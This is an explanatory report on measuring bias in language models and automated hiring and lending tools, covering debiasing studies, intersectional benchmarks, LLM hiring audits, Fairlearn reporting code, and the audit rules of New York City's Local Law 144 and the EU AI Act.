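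In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das trained Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to prefer the correct answers to 3,847 BBQ questions about gender, then tested each model on all nine categories. Accuracy improved on most categories when ambiguous and unambiguous questions were pooled, but pooling hid losses on the ambiguous questions. Accuracy on those fell significantly for physical appearance in all three models, and there were also losses for sexual orientation and disability.

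Half of the training questions had a person as the correct answer, so the models may have become more likely to name someone. That would raise accuracy on questions with enough information to answer and lower it on the rest. The drops in accuracy show that the models guessed more often, but not that the guesses were more stereotyped. BBQ's bias score for each kind of question would show whether they were.

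HEIMAT gave a more encouraging result because other categories improved. The method prompts a model to elicit its associations, then builds sets of prompts that differ only in the group they mention. It then fine-tunes the model toward making the same predictions whichever group appears.

Lan and colleagues report CrowS-Pairs scores by category for five models, three English and two French. Seven categories were untargeted, giving 35 scores that could show spillover. Of these, 26 moved closer to 50 and 9 moved away, and the average distance from 50 fell from 12.0 points to 9.7. Some changes were tiny, but CamemBERT's score on disability and TinyBERT's on sexual orientation became much worse, the latter going from 47.6 to 65.5.

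Lan and colleagues suggest that biases are related inside the model, so reducing the prominent ones partly helps the rest. However, only 7 of the 10 targeted scores moved closer to 50, about the same proportion as for the untargeted ones, so HEIMAT may simply weaken the link between any group word and what follows it.

### Why the two studies differ

*No Free Lunch* and the HEIMAT paper seem to contradict each other, but they differ in almost every choice that could affect the answer.

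| | No Free Lunch | HEIMAT |
|---|---|---|
| Models with results by category | Ten that continue a text | Five that fill in a blank |
| Method | Four, mostly without retraining | Fine-tuning |
| Targets | One category at a time | Gender and race together |
| Bias score | ICAT, which includes language ability | CrowS-Pairs, which does not |
| What counts as harm | Statistically significant worsening | No significance test |

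The choice of score probably matters most. CrowS-Pairs compares two sentences, so a model that has become worse at language, or even one that chooses at random, can get the ideal score of 50. Lan and colleagues checked language ability separately, and BERT's average on GLUE fell only from 79.2 to 79.1 after debiasing. However, most of the models received extra training on each GLUE task before the test, which could repair damage done by debiasing.

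The two papers' rates of harm are also more similar than their conclusions suggest. HEIMAT moved 26% of untargeted scores away from the ideal, and the methods in *No Free Lunch* significantly worsened 31.5%. The HEIMAT figure includes trivial changes, so it overstates the harm by comparison. But *No Free Lunch* does not report how often untargeted categories improved significantly, so readers cannot tell whether spillover was mostly bad or went both ways.

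A direct test would run HEIMAT and the four other methods on the same models and report LMS and SS separately for each category. Without such a test, the evidence supports measuring every category after debiasing, but not a general rule that improving one category makes the others worse.

### Steering vectors

Some methods do better when researchers tune them. In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025) used steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's internal activations while it runs. They built one vector for each of eight BBQ categories, using 300 pairs of prompts per category. The prompts in each pair were identical except for the answer, which was less stereotypical in one than in the other. Each vector is the main direction in which the model's activations differ between the paired prompts.

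They then used validation questions to choose the layers and strength for applying the vectors. Layers 13 and 14 of Mistral 7B separated the two kinds of answer best, and a strength of 1.6 gave the largest average gain. *No Free Lunch* instead fixed the layers and the strength in advance for all ten models.

The table gives the untreated model's accuracy on 600 test questions per category and how many percentage points each method added or removed. The last row does the same for MMLU, the measure of general ability. In Self-Debias, the model checks its own candidate answers for bias.

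| | Untreated | Prompting | Self-Debias | Fine-tuning | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 40.5 | +15.3 | +5.0 | +16.0 | +26.8 |
| Appearance | 51.8 | +10.0 | +1.7 | −0.6 | +10.5 |
| Disability | 52.3 | +8.7 | +1.7 | −1.8 | +13.7 |
| Gender | 53.0 | +3.3 | +2.2 | +6.5 | +14.0 |
| Nationality | 57.5 | +4.5 | +0.5 | +5.5 | +11.8 |
| Race | 55.5 | +6.7 | +2.9 | +4.3 | +9.0 |
| Religion | 51.2 | +14.5 | +10.8 | +16.1 | +6.8 |
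| Socioeconomic status | 55.3 | +8.5 | +1.5 | +3.7 | +10.0 |
| **Average** | **52.1** | **+8.9** | **+3.3** | **+6.2** | **+12.8** |
| **MMLU** | **50.7** | **−16.3** | **−9.7** | **−23.4** | **−3.9** |

On average, steering had the highest BBQ accuracy and the smallest loss on MMLU of the four methods. Fine-tuning did respectably except in the last row, which shows that the model lost almost half of its MMLU score. Within the individual categories, steering was the worst of the four methods on religion, and its lead over prompting on appearance was well within the margin of error.

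In a second test, on StereoSet, steering raised the untreated model's ICAT score (higher is better) from 58.2 to 62.5 for gender and from 65.9 to 68.9 for race, but lowered it from 87.6 to 83.5 for religion. The paper summarizes this as an average improvement of 1%.

Half of BBQ's questions are ambiguous, so a model that always answered "unknown" would score about 50%, close to the untreated model. Pooled accuracy therefore cannot show whether steering made the model better at using the information in a question or just more likely to decline. The average gain of 12.8 points also comes from eight differently steered models, each tested on the category its vector targets. Siddique and colleagues leave the effect of one vector on other categories, and of several vectors together, to future work. Chand and colleagues' results suggest that those effects could be harmful.

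Debiasing can also reduce bias in every category without much changing which categories are most biased. *Beyond Model Weights* (2026) studied diffusion language models, which refine many words at once instead of writing them in order. In the original model, age, physical appearance, socioeconomic status and disability had the most bias on ambiguous BBQ-style questions. Every debiasing strategy lowered the average bias, but in most of the debiased models the categories stayed in much the same order, with a rank correlation of at least 0.72 with the original. The paper reports the mean and standard deviation across categories below the category scores, so readers can see this pattern.

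### Prompts with several attributes

Two benchmarks from 2026 test combinations of attributes. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models*, from April, uses two parts of BBQ, one combining race with gender and the other race with socioeconomic status. Boufaied, De Souza Santos and Barcomb kept only questions in which the two people differ on both attributes, such as a Black man and a White woman, or a Latino taxi driver and a White dentist. They put the remaining 8,112 questions to GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B, Gemma 3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.

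Except for Llama-3, the models almost always declined ambiguous questions about race and gender (99% to 100% correct). They were less reliable on race and socioeconomic status, at 82% to 91%. When a question about race and status did contain the answer, all six models were more accurate if the answer matched the stereotype. GPT-4o, for example, got 79% of questions right when the answer matched the stereotype and 67% when it went against it.

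For race and gender, the paper reports strong stereotyping and, in five models, higher accuracy on answers that contradict the stereotype. However, the columns for the bias score and for accuracy on counter-stereotypical questions contain the same numbers in all six rows. At least one column is probably wrong, so neither finding is reliable.

The global scores were not much help either. Differential fairness was infinite in 13 of 24 cases because some subgroup received no favourable answers and the researchers did not smooth the counts. The size-weighted score was never above 0.03. The paper treats this as a sign of low disparity, but the questions cover up to 30 subgroups, and if these were equally large, no subgroup could score much above 0.03 however badly the model treated that subgroup.

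A language model can also answer the same question differently each time. When 448 of the questions were repeated 20 times, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a stereotyped wrong answer at least once on 12 of 112 ambiguous questions that asked about something negative, while Claude Sonnet 4 gave none. A single run would miss some of these errors. Consistent answers can still be wrong, since Gemma 3 gave its most common answer in 99.7% of runs but the correct one in only 87.8%.

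The April study has no matching single-attribute questions, so it cannot show whether single-attribute results predict combined ones. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) presents ComFair, which fills this gap by taking items from existing benchmarks and adding one or more attributes while keeping everything else the same. For example, a question about a man and a woman becomes one about an Asian man and an Asian woman, with the same story and correct answer. GPT-5.2 added the attributes and filtered out implausible combinations, such as "child female employee". Experts checked a 10% sample and approved 93.5% of it.

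The resulting 479,066 prompts, each paired with its original, cover four tasks: recognizing a biased statement, choosing the less biased option, continuing a text and replying in a conversation. The ten models include GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Qwen and Llama models of different sizes.

Single-attribute results failed most clearly in recognition. The table shows Claude 3.5 Sonnet's performance on statements about gender, before and after adding a race.

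| | F1 | Right answers that became wrong | Wrong answers that became right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender only | 0.471 | | |
| "White" added | 0.353 | 43.6% | 14.8% |
| "Black" added | 0.641 | 33.6% | 43.7% |

The gender-only score predicts neither of the other two. The third row also shows why the pairs are useful. Performance improved a great deal when the statement mentioned a Black person, yet a third of the model's previously correct answers became wrong.

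The shares of changed answers are better evidence than changes in F1 alone. Qwen3-8B did not change any answers when "female" was added to statements about race, but its F1 rose from 0.863 to 0.886, so the two scores must cover somewhat different sets of statements.

Choosing the less biased option was much easier. Most models scored above 0.9 with or without the extra attribute, and adding a race or gender changed F1 by less than 0.03. Single-attribute results predicted results for combined attributes well here, at least for average performance.

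When the models continued a text, adding "White" to a prompt about gender raised the bias score of all ten models, by 1 to 11 points on a 100-point scale. Adding "Black" raised it for six and lowered it for four. GPT-5.2 assigned these scores. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored the same texts, adding "Black" lowered the bias score for all six models with published figures, whereas GPT-5.2 had found an increase for four of them. Human raters agreed with GPT-5.2 on the direction of change in 35 of 40 comparisons, which supports the large changes but leaves the small ones in doubt.

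ComFair also reports that adding attributes often changed how the models rank. Some of these changes are noise. With "Black" added to the gender items, five of the ten models scored between 0.956 and 0.964 on choosing the less biased option, so tiny differences decide their order. On recognition, where the models' scores are further apart, the rankings before and after adding "Black" have a rank correlation of about 0.92.

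### Hiring decisions

Stereotype benchmarks are somewhat removed from the decisions that motivate them. Hiring tasks are a closer test, and discrimination in hiring has legal consequences. In June 2026 a US federal judge ruled that Workday, whose software screens job applicants, must face class-action claims that it discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models as screeners for about 6,000 real entry-level job postings in the US. They wrote pairs of fictitious profiles with the same education and work history but different names, one typical of Black Americans and one of White Americans, and asked the model whether to call each candidate. The gap is the signed difference in callback (selection) rates. They measured the gender gap the same way for 13 of the models. They used 24,024 pairs per model for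 race and 48,048 for gender, so the margins of error are a few tenths of a percentage point.

In the table, positive numbers favour White or male candidates.

| | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | not significant | −5.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | −0.14 | +0.11 |

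GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that favoured White names and the only one that significantly favoured men. Later models showed no significant gap or favoured Black and female candidates. Claude 3 Haiku had the largest gender gap in the study but would have passed an audit of race alone, so an audit needs to cover both race and gender.

Gao and colleagues suggest that the reversal comes from changes in how developers train models to behave. That is plausible, but the panel's only evidence from before the reversal is one model from 2023. The direction of the bias may also depend on the job. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that models in earlier research commonly favour women, but also cites a study in which ChatGPT reproduced the masculine framing of job advertisements in male-dominated fields.

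Small gaps can also hide many changed decisions. Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black candidates by 3.0 points, but changing the name changed its decision in 15% of pairs, and most of these changes cancelled each other out. Gemma-4-31B's decision changed in 2% of pairs. Applicants have reason to care about how often decisions change as well as the gap.

The audit's profiles combined race and gender, so all four subgroups could be compared, but Gao and colleagues report only one race gap and one gender gap for each model. A model could therefore favour Black women and disadvantage Black men without showing a race gap. Both candidates in each pair were the same age, so the audit does not measure bias against older workers, one of the groups in the Workday case. The newest model tested dates from April 2026, and the panel excludes the largest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so the results may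 not apply to them.

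## How to lay out the results

Readers can calculate the per-attribute gaps from each subgroup's selection rate and size, but they can't recover the subgroup rates from those gaps. A report therefore needs two tables, one comparing the methods and one showing how each method affects each subgroup.

### Two tables for the lender

The first table covers the lender's four models and a threshold baseline. The baseline applies a separate cut-off for each subgroup to the untreated model's scores, loosened until its intersectional gap matches model Y's. The figures are invented, except for the last row, which gives the average gaps that a perfectly fair model would show from sampling noise alone. The test set has 800 applicants, of whom 360 would repay, and every model approves 360. Gaps are in percentage points of selection rate, with 95% intervals in brackets.

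| | Accuracy | MCC | Sex gap | Race gap | Worst attribute | Intersectional gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated model | 80% | 0.60 | 10 (3–17) | 20 (13–27) | 20 | 30 (21–39) |
| Model X | 79% | 0.58 | 20 (13–27) | 0 (0–7) | 20 | 20 (10–30) |
| Model Y | 78% | 0.56 | 6 (0–13) | 6 (0–13) | 6 | 12 (2–22) |
| Model Z | 79% | 0.58 | 0 (0–7) | 0 (0–7) | 0 | 20 (10–30) |
| Threshold baseline | 78.5% | 0.57 | 1 (0–8) | 11 (4–18) | 11 | 12 (2–22) |
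| Fair model, noise only | | | 2.8 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 7.2 |

MCC ranks the models in the same order as accuracy here because every model approves the same number of people. With different approval rates, the two rankings could differ. The intervals for the intersectional gap are somewhat too narrow. None of the intervals accounts for the variation between retrained models, so a real report would also give the standard deviation across retraining runs.

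The second table gives each subgroup's selection rate, with the change from the untreated model in brackets.

| | Men A | Women A | Men B | Women B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Untreated model | 60% | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| Model X | 55% (−5) | 35% (−15) | 55% (+15) | 35% (+5) |
| Model Y | 51% (−9) | 45% (−5) | 45% (+5) | 39% (+9) |
| Model Z | 55% (−5) | 35% (−15) | 35% (−5) | 55% (+25) |
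| Threshold baseline | 51% (−9) | 50% (0) | 40% (0) | 39% (+9) |

The tables should also include the true positive rate, false positive rate and accuracy for each subgroup, which the example omits for brevity. A note under the tables should give the fairness metric, whether it is computed from decisions or scores, and which methods need each applicant's sex and race at decision time.

### Why the lender can choose Y

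Suppose the lender wrote down its rule before testing. The main score is the intersectional gap, the limit is 15 points, and the lender will choose the most accurate model within the limit that it can lawfully use. Only model Y and the threshold baseline are within the limit. The baseline is half a point more accurate, or four applicants out of 800, but it needs every applicant's sex and race, which US credit law forbids using. The lender therefore chooses Y.

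There is good evidence that Y is better than the untreated model. Its intersectional gap is 18 points smaller, and the margin of error would be about 13 points even if the lender had tested the two models on separate samples. The 8-point difference between Y and Z is within that margin, so the reason to choose Y over Z is the rule, not proof that Y is fairer.

The limit also affects which models qualify. At 25 points, X and Z would both qualify with 79% accuracy, and at 10 points no model would. The report should state the limit and the reason for it.

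Z should stay in the tables, because a reader who cares only about sex and race separately would prefer it. The report could describe it like this:

> Model Z has no measured gap by sex or by race and is one point more accurate than model Y. However, it approves 55% each of men of race A and women of race B, and 35% each of women of race A and men of race B. It approves 30 fewer women of race A than the untreated model does. The lender rejected model Z because its intersectional gap of 20 points exceeds the limit of 15. The test is too small to establish that Y's gap is smaller than Z's.

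### Producing the tables in software

Fairlearn, an open-source Python library, can produce most of these figures with a class called `MetricFrame`. It takes the true labels, the predictions, one or more metrics and one or more columns of protected attributes:

```
from fairlearn.metrics import MetricFrame, count, selection_rate

frame = MetricFrame(
    metrics={"people": count, "selection rate": selection_rate},
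    y_true=labels,
    y_pred=decisions,
    sensitive_features=applicants[["sex", "race"]],
)

frame.by_group                         # one row per subgroup
frame.difference()["selection rate"]   # highest minus lowest
```

With both the sex and race columns, `MetricFrame` splits people by every combination of the two, so `by_group` has four rows and the difference for model Z is 20 points. It does not add rows for all women or all of race A. To get those, the user has to build one frame with only the sex column and another with only the race column, and both give a difference of zero for model Z.

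By default, Fairlearn subtracts the lowest group's value from the highest. The option `method="to_overall"` returns the largest distance from the overall value, which is 10 points for model Z. Fairlearn's equalized odds function defaults to the larger of the gaps in true positive rate and false positive rate, which is 5 points in the first loan example. Setting `agg="mean"` averages the two gaps and gives 3.75. A report should state which options it used.

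`MetricFrame` can also treat one attribute as a control. If the user passes sex as the protected attribute and race as the control, the result is a separate sex gap for each race. For model Z, the gap is 20 points in both races, which the two per-attribute frames do not show. The difference has no sign, so only the group table shows that the gap favours men in race A and women in race B.

Recent versions can compute bootstrap intervals, but for a highest-minus-lowest gap these almost never include zero.

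In AI Fairness 360, IBM's toolkit, the user names the privileged and unprivileged groups, and the selection-rate difference keeps its sign. The user should not average the values for sex and race, because positive and negative values can cancel out. Mim and colleagues found that the fairness tools still under maintenance supported only Python and R, and that half of them could both detect and reduce bias.

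### What New York City's law requires

Some employers already have to publish results by attribute and by combination of attributes. New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment in hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results on its website.

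For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor computes an impact ratio for each category:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the category}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected category}} .$$

The auditor does this separately for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for the combinations of the two. The summary must give the number of applicants, the selection rate and the impact ratio for each category, and the number of people whose category is unknown. The law does not cover age or disability.

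The city's rules include a worked example with about 2,600 applicants. These are its lowest ratios:

| Comparison | Lowest impact ratio | Category | Applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.979 | Women | 1,181 |
| Race or ethnicity | 0.84 | Black or African American | 390 |
| Combination | 0.789 | Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 |

Only the combination's ratio falls below the 0.8 threshold of the 80% rule, also called the four-fifths rule. But the tool selected 7 of the 17 women in that group, and selecting one more would have raised their ratio to 0.90.

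The auditor may also leave out the ratio of any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. Without the 17 women, who make up 0.7%, the lowest ratio would be 0.806, for Black men, so whether this audit shows a ratio below 0.8 depends on one optional exclusion. Readers can still see the exclusion, because the summary must give the category's number of applicants and selection rate, along with the auditor's justification.

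Many tools score candidates instead of selecting them, so the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each category that scores above the median of all applicants. This can miss a gap in who is selected. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply, and 100 of each score above the median, so both impact ratios are 1. If the employer interviews only the top 40, and 30 of them are men, the selection rates are 15% and 5%, and the women's impact ratio is 0.33.

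### What the published audits show

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The low number does not prove that employers are breaking the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software. *Null Compliance* (2024), an earlier study of the law, is named after this problem.

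At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. All the low ratios were for race or combinations of attributes, so audits that compared only men and women would have missed them. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-White group's rate was less than four-fifths of a White group's. The other sets had no clear pattern.

How common low ratios appear depends heavily on whether one counts ratios or audits. According to Gerchick and colleagues, the earlier study covered 13 reports with 386 ratios, of which 96% were above 0.8. At that rate, a report with about 30 ratios would contain about one low ratio on average. "96% of ratios" and "53% of audits" come from different samples, but they could easily describe similar results.

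Missing data is a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, race or sex was unknown for some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could shift the results. If a category has $n$ known applicants, the tool selected $s$ of them, and $x$ applicants are unknown, the category's true selection rate could be anywhere in the range

$$\frac{s}{n+x} \;\le\; \text{selection rate} \;\le\; \frac{s+x}{n+x} .$$

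The city's worked example has 250 applicants of unknown sex or race. If all of them were Black, the impact ratio for Black applicants could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27, compared with the published 0.84. Under the same extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios in the real audits could be below 0.8. When Gerchick and colleagues made the more plausible assumption that the unknown applicants had the same demographic mix as the rest, the figure was 28%, which is still too high to ignore.

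Other faults concern the data and the formula:

- In 54% of audits, at least one ratio was above 1. This is impossible under the city's formula, so the auditor had not compared against the most selected category.
- Employers may pool their data with that of other users of the same tool, so a reader often cannot tell how much of an audit describes the employer that published it.
- 16% of the reports used test data instead of real applicants. One auditor had generated the scores at random, which says nothing about the tool.

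### Enforcement and current status

The law took effect in July 2023 and is still in force. Penalties are up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published in 2025.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), given to the City Council, reports that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had no new resources for the task and had not received many complaints.

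The New York State Comptroller reviewed the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement ineffective. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes the findings. The department found one problem in 32 published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. When the staff called the city's hotline about hiring tools, operators misrouted 75% of the calls, which may partly explain the lack of complaints. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

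Enforcement may now become stricter. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a department with a larger budget, more staff, a new data analysis division and a commissioner who has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. It recommends that companies list their automated hiring tools but mentions no fines under Local Law 144. The New York City Council has also passed *Local Law No. 25*, which requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

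Other places have not copied the audit requirement. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) compares New York's law with two newer ones. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and it requires them to tell employees that they use AI. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires detailed notices but no bias audit. Courts there may consider evidence of bias testing, so employers still have a reason to test for bias.

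### The EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act classifies software for hiring and for assessing people's creditworthiness as high-risk. The provider, usually the developer, must write technical documentation before selling such a system. Annex IV of the Act requires this documentation to include the overall expected accuracy and "the degrees of accuracy for specific persons or groups of persons" on whom the system is meant to be used. Where appropriate, the instructions for businesses that use the system must also describe its performance on those groups.

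This duty is broader than New York's in that it is not limited to sex and race. But the Act doesn't specify the groups or a formula, and it doesn't require combinations of attributes. The documentation is also for regulators, not the public.

Accuracy by group can also miss a disparity in decisions. The lender in the first loan example was 80% accurate for both men and women but approved 50% of men and 40% of women. Annex IV separately requires the metrics the provider used to measure potentially discriminatory impacts, and the selection-rate gaps would fit there.

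The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than 2 December 2027 for systems such as hiring and credit tools, and no later than 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Providers can check the amended text of the Act for the date that applies to them.

### Should there be one headline number?

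Neither law sets a fairness score that a tool must reach. An employer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.5 complies with Local Law 144 as long as it publishes the audit and sends the notices, although it may still face a discrimination claim. A legal limit would need a numerical threshold, which is one argument for a single score.

Choosing a method also requires some way to rank the options. In the lender's first table, X is the only model that another model, Z, matches or beats in every column. Each of the others has some advantage, so the table alone doesn't show which is best. A leaderboard with more methods and attributes would have the same problem. Naming one score in advance provides a ranking and stops researchers from choosing a flattering score afterwards.

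The main argument against reporting a single number is that the choice of number determines whose treatment the reader sees. Z ranks first on the worst-attribute score and joint third on the intersectional gap, but readers can't tell from either rank that women of race A lost 30 loans. Developers also tend to improve whatever score they are ranked by. For example, Foulds and colleagues' classifiers each did better on the score they were trained to improve.

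People can also treat a score with a threshold as a certificate. Gerchick and colleagues found an auditor that declared that tools had "passed" even when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. They found no audit by that firm in which a tool had failed in any respect.

Both arguments are sound, but they apply in different situations. A headline number works when every method is tested on the same people with the same groups, and the groups are large enough for the limit to be meaningful. The lender's choice meets these conditions, and so does a leaderboard with a fixed test set, provided the per-attribute gaps appear beside the ranking.

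If the lender had 20 people per subgroup instead of 200, the margin of error on a difference between two subgroups would be roughly 31 points, about twice the lender's limit of 15. In that case, the worst-attribute score would be a better headline result, and the report should list the subgroup results as unresolved.

Comparisons of published audits from different employers do not meet these conditions. The applicants differ, the share with unknown race or sex differs, and some audits pool data from several companies. Ranking employers by their lowest impact ratio would mostly favor those with few small categories, so it is better to publish the full tables without a ranking.

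In law, a limit is more useful as a reason to investigate than as a verdict. The US four-fifths rule already works roughly this way, since the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law calls it a rule of thumb and courts don't treat it as the legal standard. New York could similarly require employers to explain any ratio below 0.8 that is too low to be sampling noise. The ratio for the 17 women in the city's example would not trigger this requirement, but the same ratio among several hundred applicants could.
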